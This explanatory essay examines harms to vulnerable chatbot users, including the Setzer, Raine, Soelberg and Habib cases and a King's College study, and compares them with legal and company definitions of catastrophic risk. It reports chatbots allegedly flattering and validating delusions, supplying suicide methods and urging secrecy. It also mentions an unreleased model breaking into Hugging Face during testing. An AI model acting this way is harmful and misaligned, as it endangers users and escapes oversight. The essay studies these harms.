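# Harms to vulnerable chatbot users, and where they belong in AI safeguard priorities

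## The usual division between embarrassing outputs and catastrophic misuse

Some chatbot users are children, and some are in the middle of a mental health crisis. Families have sued chatbot makers over suicides, and doctors and journalists have described users whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation. Many of the cases involving minors come from companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends, partners or characters over many conversations. Other cases involve general-purpose assistants, where an often suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

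All of these are vulnerable-user harms, meaning serious harms that people suffer through their own conversations with a chatbot, with no malicious actor needed. They fit badly into a common way of discussing AI safety priorities, which contrasts outputs that embarrass the developer with outputs that help someone kill many people.

A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop a model or product from causing harm. Developers train models to decline some requests. They also use classifiers, programs that sort messages or users into groups such as "at risk" and "not at risk", to decide when to block a reply or alert a human reviewer. Age checks are safeguards too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) and continuous monitoring of what the model does.

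Safeguards use computing power and scarce staff time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that one new monitoring system at OpenAI has a computing overhead of roughly 20%. A safeguard that triggers too often also harms people. For example, a filter that stops every conversation mentioning suicide also blocks nurses, novelists and grieving relatives. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, partly because a refusal can fail somebody looking for important help. Developers therefore have to set priorities, and the two-way division is one proposal for how to do so.

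### Four terms

Reputational harm is damage to the developer's standing from an output that looks bad, whether or not anyone is seriously hurt. Suppose a shop's support bot writes an obscene poem about the shop and a customer posts a screenshot. Nobody is injured, but the company that made the model has to answer questions from reporters. Anthropic similarly distinguishes in its constitution between harms to the world and "reputational, legal, political, or financial" harms to Anthropic itself. Psychological harm to users is a harm to the world, though one event can cause both kinds of harm.

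Uplift harm is harm done by a malicious person whom the model made more capable, above all with weapons of mass destruction. The standard example is a person with basic scientific training who could not have produced a dangerous pathogen alone but does so with a model's guidance. Uplift depends on what the person could have done without the model, so a fact found in any library book gives none, even if it looks alarming in a screenshot. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them.

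Press salience is how likely the press is to report a harm widely when it occurs. For example, a famous chatbot's racist joke has high press salience, while bad advice to one person about a tax form has almost none.

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity, which for simplicity can be a number of deaths. Suppose one hypothetical flaw creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, so its expected harm is 10 deaths a year. Another almost certainly contributes to 10 separate deaths a year, so its expected harm is the same. The first flaw will most likely produce no news stories in a lifetime, while the second will produce several every year.

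### The argument for a two-way division

People who favor this division argue that an embarrassing output reaches the company within hours, through screenshots, journalists and annoyed customers, and damages the company itself. A weapons safeguard with a hole in it looks the same as one that works until somebody exploits it, and then most of the harm falls on strangers. A company that fixes whatever hurts it will therefore keep fixing embarrassments, which its press office already pushes it to do. They conclude that marginal effort, meaning the next unit of staff time or money, should go to rare catastrophic misuse, because it would prevent more harm there beyond what others will prevent anyway.

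A second argument for the division concerns credibility. When a model refuses both to write a racy story and to explain how to culture a deadly pathogen, and gives much the same reason for each, users and engineers may come to see all safety work as prudishness. On this view, preventing embarrassing outputs and preventing catastrophic misuse need separate names, so that people who scorn the first aim don't also dismiss the second.

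Events at OpenAI in 2026 support the premise about visibility. The monitoring system with the 20% overhead became mandatory for the company's most capable training runs after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do and so had not been running the monitoring on it. The model acted by itself, so this is not a case of uplift, but the lesson about unseen gaps still applies. The *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July is weaker evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, presents the report alongside OpenAI's claim that the team still exists.

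The claim that effort drifts away from catastrophic misuse is harder to defend, at least for the largest companies. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 assessment from AI Lab Watch, a site that grades developers on safety, describes how four companies changed their position within a few months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had previously maintained that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. In 2025, without an attack forcing them to, all four began to concede that their strongest models might have them, and to base their case for safety on classifiers and on security against theft. The assessment credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their classifiers hold up, finds almost no information from Google DeepMind, and calls xAI's claims dubious.

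In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, based on its own evaluations. Such testing gives a developer some of the feedback that the press cannot. Low-stakes filters may also help improve high-stakes ones. Far more people try to get around a ban on erotica than a ban on weapons advice, and their successes reveal weak filtering methods early, when little is at stake.

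### Where companies and California draw the catastrophic line

The two-way argument needs an account of what counts as catastrophic, and several now exist in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, compares twelve developers' published safety frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add protection. All twelve contain some commitment to safeguards on released models. The threats that recur most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Automated AI research involves no malicious user, so the catastrophic side of the division is already somewhat wider than uplift harm.

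A few frameworks cover a wider range of harms. Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's includes persuasion and manipulation. But METR's table of covered threats has no entry for suicide, delusion or emotional reliance (attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations).

OpenAI's framework shows why such harms drop out. The company reserves the term "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability gets the closest tracking only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

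1. There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability.
3. The harm would reach the severity just described.
4. The outcome is "net new", so that nobody could bring it about, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. The damage is immediate or beyond remedy.

Suicides linked to chatbots would satisfy the fifth criterion, and arguably the first two. Whether they satisfy the third is unclear, because OpenAI does not require the thousands of casualties to come from one event. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because suicide and psychosis are much older than chatbots, so one would have to show that chatbots cause them on a new scale. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is close to an official version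 of the two-way argument. It also means that a harm's absence from the framework does not prove that OpenAI neglects it.

California has put a lower number into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) sets out. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

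- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act does not count information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. Summaries of it tend to omit some of these details. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing shortly before enactment, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths and leaves out serious injuries. In an earlier analysis by the same committee, the threshold was more than 100 people.

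For vulnerable users the words "single incident" matter more than the figure. A definition with a threshold keeps only part of the sum for expected harm:

$$\sum_{i \,:\, s_i > S} p_i \, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is now the toll of one incident and $S$ is the cutoff, in California 50 people. Two hundred people who die separately, each after their own conversations, add 200 to the full sum and nothing to this one. Even a cutoff of zero would not bring them in, because encouraging a suicide is not among the three kinds of conduct.

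The act's reporting duty has the same gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A single death can qualify, but only if it results from a loss of control over the model or from tampering with or theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. On a plain reading, developers don't have to report a death that follows conversations with a chatbot that was working as released. The act also covers only developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so it excludes a companion app whose maker trained a smaller model.

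The division extends beyond one bill. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, describes states considering bills on frontier models in parallel with bills on companion chatbots, and California has a separate law on companion chatbots. Company documents make the same division. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, explains how the company meets the new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). One of its four risk categories is "harmful manipulation", but the examples given for it are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, rather than a chatbot that draws a lonely person into a delusion.

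### Four cells, two of them filled

Press salience and expected harm are separate quantities, and a harm can be high or low on either. That gives four combinations.

| | Low expected harm | High expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High press salience** | A shop's support bot writes an obscene poem about the shop (reputational harm) | A teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot (vulnerable-user harm) |
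| **Low press salience** | A chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours | A model gives a would-be attacker useful help with a pathogen, and nobody else finds out (uplift harm) |

The grid places uplift harm among the harms the press misses because it classifies the conversation in which the safeguard failed. A biological attack would be front-page news worldwide, but most such failures will never lead to one, and the developer can act on them only while they are still invisible. The grid covers this earlier period because the two-way argument is about it.

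The two-way division covers only the top left and bottom right cells. Leaving out the bottom left does no damage, since errors such as wrong opening hours don't need a safety team's attention. But leaving out the top right omits harms that are both serious and widely publicized. Newspapers in many countries covered the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose parents sued the makers of the chatbots their sons had used. Two cases cannot establish that the expected harm is high, which depends on how often chatbots contribute to such deaths among all their users. But they are enough to refute the rule of thumb, encouraged by the division, that a harm's presence in the headlines is a reason to think it minor. A defender of the division could reply that publicity will lead companies to address these harms anyway, so additional effort should still go to uplift. That may be right,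 but it depends on how companies respond to publicity, which the grid doesn't show.

Stamos, in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course, divides the field more finely, by who or what causes the harm: the AI system itself, the system unintentionally, a human using it as a tool, or widespread adoption. A chatbot that feeds a delusion would go in the second group with ordinary malfunctions, though a sycophantic companion may be doing just what its makers trained it to do. The safety section of the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June has two headings, one for frontier models and one for "Youth safety". The second covers the teenager in the top right cell, but there is no equivalent heading for an adult in the same position.

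## Documented cases of harm to chatbot users

Most of what the public knows about these harms comes from lawsuits. The complaint that opens a suit is weak evidence by itself, because the plaintiff's lawyers write it, choose the worst messages from what may be thousands, and file it before any court has tested its claims. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks readers to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right that complaints are often incomplete.

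Complete chat logs are strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote, though they leave out most of what was happening in the person's life. Clinicians can establish that someone was psychotic, which can't be determined from a log alone, but they see only the people who reach them. Surveys and forum posts cover more people, but usually nobody checks whether the accounts are accurate.

The number of complaints can also overstate the evidence of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints against OpenAI from 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The eight states coordinated their suits, share counsel and use long identical passages, so their complaints are closer to one piece of evidence about what happened to users than to eight.

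### Four cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had exchanged messages with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, a companion app whose users create characters and talk to them. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became intensely attached to the chatbot and increasingly isolated. She also alleges that he expressed suicidal thoughts to it moments before his death and that it replied by telling him to "come home" (Nolan, 2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*). Her complaint contains screenshots of highly sexualised messages between him and the chatbot, and she alleges that he got neither adequate support nor a referral to a helpline.

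PolitiFact reported that Character Technologies, the app's maker, denied the allegations in a court document. Anyone who knows what happened next will read "come home" as an invitation to die, but a chatbot playing a lover could produce the same line as part of a romance. A year later, in March 2025, Garcia's lawyers found chatbots on the app that used her dead son's name and picture. Nolan's outlet, *Fortune*, reviewed the accounts itself. The company removed them for violating its terms.

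Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for homework in September 2024. He also asked it about music, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics, and later began writing to it about his mental health. His parents allege that he told it about suicidal thoughts that December. He died by suicide in April 2025. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports their allegations that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, helped him write a suicide note, advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt, and drew him away from people who could have supported him.

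Arshad reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. The ratio is weaker evidence against ChatGPT than it seems, because a message urging someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide. By OpenAI's count, reported in The Star's *OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame in teen’s death by suicide* (2025), ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. Both counts can be accurate. More troubling for the company, its systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content, and the family alleges that OpenAI detected how serious the conversations were and let them continue.

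According to OpenAI's court filing, Raine told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The company argues that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December 2025 update adds that the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to check much of the record.

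On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that some of its safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. His conversations with ChatGPT led to her death, though she took no part in them. Soelberg had divorced in 2018 and struggled with alcohol, and police reports from late 2018 onwards describe suicide threats and attempts. From October 2024 he posted videos about chatbots online, including many of his own conversations with them. He called ChatGPT "Bobby" and considered it his best friend.

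According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. A separate suit by Adams's estate alleges that the chatbot convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg published many of the exchanges, so outsiders can check some of these claims independently. In one exchange, ChatGPT accepted his theory that his mother had tried to poison him, and in another it put his risk of delusion near zero. In the federal case, OpenAI reportedly asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because of the parallel one in state court.

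Soelberg's own death fits the definition of vulnerable-user harm. His mother's death does not quite fit, because he was the one talking to ChatGPT. Her death is not a clear case of uplift harm either, because ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg a reason to kill rather than any new ability to do so.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, and his family sued OpenAI in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents them, describes him as a healthy boy at the top of his class with no history of mental health problems. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began to act as a philosophy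 mentor, introduced dark ideas about existence without being asked and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

Habib's father describes "a few conversations" over three months, a very different pattern from Raine's hundreds of messages about self-harm. But Habib's case is the least tested of the four, because the whole account comes from the family and its lawyers, including the statement that police found no family or emotional cause for the death.

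### Five kinds of harm

The harms in these and other cases fall into five groups, and one person can suffer several of them. Setzer's case, for example, involves suicide, emotional reliance and sexual content shown to a minor.

**Suicide and self-harm.** Some allegations concern things the chatbot wrote, such as information about methods or advice to keep a secret. In June 2026, for example, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Other allegations concern things the chatbot failed to do, such as giving a helpline number or ending the conversation. Logs can settle many disputes about what a chatbot wrote, but disputes about what it failed to do also require a view about what a chatbot ought to do.

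**Delusion and mania.** A delusion is a false belief held firmly against the evidence, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, often with very little sleep. Besides Habib's family, Tech Justice Law represents two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Their lawyers say both are recovering.

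Like OpenAI, Google faces such allegations. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who died by suicide in October 2025, alleges that Google's Gemini convinced his son he was on a secret mission to free a sentient AI wife.

Clinical evidence is available in a few cases. After a man in Maine killed his wife in February 2025, a state forensic psychologist testified that the man had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed his wife had become part machine. This testimony is better evidence of his state of mind than a legal complaint would be, but it does not establish where the belief came from.

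**Emotional reliance.** This harm seldom reaches a court unless something worse follows. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) tells the story of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. Researchers have to look outside court records to find people who lose sleep, friends or working hours to a chatbot and never sue. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They used language models to help assign each post one main theme, and put 176 posts under addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships, and 153 under relapse, recovery and support.

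The researchers' percentages appear to be based on roughly 1,185 posts rather than the full 2,428. People go to a forum about chatbot addiction because they think they have a problem, so the percentages can't be generalised to ordinary users. The posts are more useful as descriptions of what reliance feels like. In one post, as summarised by the researchers, a lonely person who had used the chatbot for about a year was overcome with guilt and shame after it gave a distressing reply.

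**Sexual or manipulative content for minors.** Two Texas families sued Character.AI over an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old. According to Nolan, their lawyers allege that a chatbot told one of the two to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Meta's case is unusual because the evidence came from an internal document. The Los Angeles Times reports that Reuters obtained details of the document, which allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta replied that such conversations should not be allowed and that it was revising the document. The document can't show how many children had such conversations, but it does show that the risk did not come only from a malfunctioning model.

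**Dangerous medical advice.** A Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked lung artery (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another case, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026. According to her chat records, she had asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose of her medication because she felt it slowed her thinking. ChatGPT encouraged her and drew up a several-week plan, and by the end of it she was taking none.

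Medical advice cases are the closest to ordinary product error, because a user does not have to be lonely, young or deluded to be harmed this way. But in the Seattle exchange, as in the other cases, the chatbot went along with the user, who wanted to take less medicine.

### The King's College London study

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest clinically reviewed collection of accounts of harm to chatbot users. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them, collected the accounts through a web form. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it received 137 first-hand responses and 100 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The researchers, most of them at King's College London, removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, leaving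 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. The main counts include only features marked as present.

The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, or 55%. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved persecutory beliefs, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs, according to the account. The raters did not code validation as present in the other 52, but this does not show that those chatbots pushed back. Respondents did not all get the same detailed questions, and some accounts may not mention validation that occurred.

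The people described in the 185 reports had a median age of 35, and 13 were under 18. About two thirds of the reports concerned ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity. Among respondents who gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. Social isolation appears in 105 reports, relationship breakdown in 61, hospital admission in 39 and job loss in 31. Four second-hand reports describe a death by suicide. Only eight reports mention recovery.

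The raters often disagreed at first about whether a person was deluded. They gave the same rating in 70.8% of reports, which means they differed on about 54 of them. Since two raters would sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52, or moderate, for both delusions and validation by the chatbot. It was 0.27 for harm to others and 1.00 for death by suicide. The count of four deaths is therefore a reliable reading of the reports, but another pair of clinicians might well have counted more or fewer than 102 for delusions.

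First-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that they could almost come from two separate studies:

| Feature coded as present | First-hand (95 reports) | Second-hand (90 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First episode of a new mental illness suspected | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
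| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations. People in the middle of a delusion often cannot recognise the belief as a symptom, so they are poor witnesses to it. Relatives may also write mainly about the most severe or conspicuous cases. The difference is reversed in the rows on the chatbot's behaviour, probably because relatives often have not read the messages that users received.

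The last row is mostly an artefact, because the second-hand form did not ask about earlier diagnoses. This omission also affects the overall figure of 32.4% of the 185 reports mentioning a previous mental illness, which could give the impression that most of these people had been well. More than half of those who reported on themselves already had a diagnosis.

The study cannot show how common these harms are, because everyone in it chose to report harm to a support group and the total number of users they came from is unknown. If the same form had gone to a random sample of ChatGPT users, the share with delusions would surely have been far lower than 55%. The study also cannot show that chatbots caused the harm, because the accounts are retrospective, nobody verified the diagnoses, and there is no comparison group of similar people who did not use chatbots. The researchers acknowledge these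 limits and present their results as an early safety signal.

Their interests also differ. Two of them have research funding from OpenAI for unrelated work, and another runs the Human Line Project.

Most of the 86 reports that give a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. This timing has several possible explanations. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues point out that the number of users was growing too. The form also opened in August 2025, when anyone filling it in was likely to be describing something recent.

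## Who counts as a vulnerable user

Most of the people in the King's College London reports were adults, and many of the accounts mention no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. A developer who protected only children and people with a known illness would have missed many of them, but treating every user as fragile would annoy and obstruct many people who are fine.

Bioethicists have argued over the word "vulnerable" for decades. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) starts from a common definition of a vulnerable person as someone who runs an increased risk of harm or is less able than usual to protect themselves from it. "Increased" needs a baseline, because anybody can fall ill, grieve or believe a lie. For safeguards, the relevant people are those at more than ordinary risk.

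Rogers and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued in 1985 that people are always vulnerable to a particular person and a particular threat. The woman in Seattle, for example, was vulnerable to bad advice about the dose of her epilepsy medication. So we can't say whether a user is vulnerable without specifying the threat.

### Three accounts of vulnerability

The oldest account of vulnerability is a list of groups. The Belmont Report, which set out American principles for research on human subjects in 1979, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. For chatbots, the list would be children and people with a psychiatric diagnosis. A list is easy to apply, but it lumps together people who differ and misses vulnerable people who aren't in any of its groups. *Shared decision making in mental health* points out that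 people with a mental illness may have different vulnerabilities, or none, and that the label can bring stigma and overprotection. Overprotection has done harm in medicine, where researchers kept children, pregnant women and people with mental illnesses out of studies, so doctors knew less about how to treat them.

A second account, by Rogers and colleagues, separates inherent vulnerability, which comes from having a body and needing other people, from situational vulnerability, which comes from a person's circumstances. A flood may leave an insured family in a rich country vulnerable for a few weeks and a poor family elsewhere vulnerable permanently. Grief, isolation and sleeplessness can also cause temporary or permanent vulnerability. Both inherent and situational vulnerability can be dispositional, meaning they could become a problem, or occurrent, meaning they already are one.

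The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains that, in her model, layers may come from inside a person or from outside, and a "trigger" turns a layer from a risk into a harm. Some layers cascade, making others worse. Suppose an anxious student moves to a new city, sleeps badly and starts talking to a chatbot at night. The lost sleep worsens the anxiety and leaves more hours for the chatbot. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* notes that people can gain and lose layers one at a time. Layers describe people more accurately than a fixed label does, but they are much harder for a company to track.

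On the third account, the product itself creates or deepens the vulnerability. Rogers and colleagues call vulnerability "pathogenic" when it comes from an abusive relationship, an oppressive society or a misguided attempt to help. Their main example is the Australian government's 2007 intervention in Aboriginal communities, which in their view created new vulnerabilities among the people it was supposed to protect. They were writing about people and governments, a decade before ChatGPT, but it seems fair to extend the idea to a companion chatbot that discourages its user from seeing friends.

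Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, go further and argue that all interaction between people and AI involves some vulnerability, and that how much depends on design. This claim alone is too general for setting priorities, but it implies that design choices are among the causes of vulnerability, and causes affect who owes what. A company whose product isolated a user owes that user more than a company whose user was already alone. In this case at least, Rogers and colleagues are right to reject Goodin's view that the history of a relationship makes no difference to the duty to help.

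### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The system must also aim to materially distort the person's behaviour, or have that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. The ban doesn't require intent to harm, according to the European Commission's online text of Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble. The recital also covers harm that builds up over time, which fits cases that develop over months.

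The difficulty is the list of causes, which Galli and Novelli read as exhaustive. "Disability" means a long-term impairment, and the recital's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, so it is unclear whether temporary states count. The ban may not cover someone who has barely slept in the week since a parent's death, though almost any clinician would worry about them.

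The Commission's guidelines take a broad view of vulnerability that includes emotional and cognitive susceptibility, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. This widens the kinds of weakness covered but doesn't change the list of causes. Galli and Novelli propose treating interaction with an AI system as itself a "specific social situation". Their reading would extend the ban to vulnerability created by the product, but it strains the word "specific", since hundreds of millions of people are in that situation every week.

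Lawyers may be able to avoid deciding who counts as vulnerable. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide, lists chatbots that promote self-harm under the neighbouring Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation. That provision doesn't require proof that the user was vulnerable, only that the system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and that the other conditions hold.

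### Four hard examples

| User | Group account | Situation account | Product account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with no psychiatric history who becomes deluded over months | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable only if isolated, sleepless or similar | Vulnerable, after a time |
| Healthy 17-year-old doing homework | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Nurse asking about self-harm for work | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
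| User who hides their distress | Depends on age and diagnosis | Vulnerable | Possibly vulnerable |

Under the group account, the deluded adult never counts as vulnerable. Under the situation account, the adult may count only late, because the isolation and lost sleep can result from the conversations. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions related to sycophancy, includes a contrasting case. A user described a friend with existing mental health problems who, after several months with ChatGPT, was sharing long AI-written texts about alternate realities and calling another friend a prophet. This is one second-hand post, which the researchers paraphrased. If it is accurate, a list of vulnerable groups might have included this person from the first day, but it could not have shown when the danger rose.

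The group account counts the 17-year-old as vulnerable even while doing algebra, which is odd because nothing about the task is dangerous. Yet Adam Raine and Mathias Habib both used ChatGPT for schoolwork before the conversations that their families blame. Luna's model handles this better because it treats age as a layer that may have no effect for years and then matter a great deal. A developer who can't predict the trigger has a reason to use age as a rough default, even though people don't change much on the day they turn 18.

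The nurse does not count as vulnerable under any of the three accounts. The subject of a message is only evidence about the person who sent it, and often weak evidence. The sender's job is not conclusive either, because a nurse whose patient has just died may ask the same question for a different reason.

A user who hides their distress is vulnerable whether or not anyone knows it. Whether the developer should have noticed is a separate question. As Galli and Novelli describe it, a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices protects consumers whose weaknesses a trader should reasonably anticipate. That test is sensible for assigning blame, but it would be a bad way to define vulnerability, because a developer could then reduce the number of users who count as vulnerable by not looking for them.

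### Neighbouring kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | Who is hurt | Who intends harm | Does the user seek the dangerous output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational harm | The developer | Usually nobody | Often, for a screenshot |
| Uplift harm | Strangers | The user | Yes |
| Fraud with AI tools | The target, who may be vulnerable | The fraudster | Yes, but the user is the fraudster |
| Vulnerable-user harm | The user | No malicious actor needed | Sometimes |

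Fraud belongs in the comparison because Article 5(1)(b) can cover it. The guidelines' examples, as listed by the law firm Wiggin, include deceptive offers aimed at older people and a mental health chatbot that exploits its users. The deceptive offers require someone who wants the victim's money, but a chatbot can end up exploiting its users because a company measured success by time spent in the app.

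Vulnerable users are hard to identify from their requests alone. A person developing a delusion does not ask for anything dangerous. They ask whether their theory is correct, and the chatbot can harm them by agreeing. A suicidal user may ask directly for information that could kill them. Judged by the message alone, that request looks like misuse, but the person asking is also the person in danger. A developer who treated it as a breach of the rules might suspend the account of someone in crisis.

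These questions also avoid a dispute about whether the model was working properly. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts threats to human autonomy in the systemic group. Like Stamos's division, these categories leave unclear where a chatbot that reinforces a delusion belongs.

### When the user hurts someone else

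In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, has pleaded not guilty to murder. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over Ikner's use of ChatGPT.

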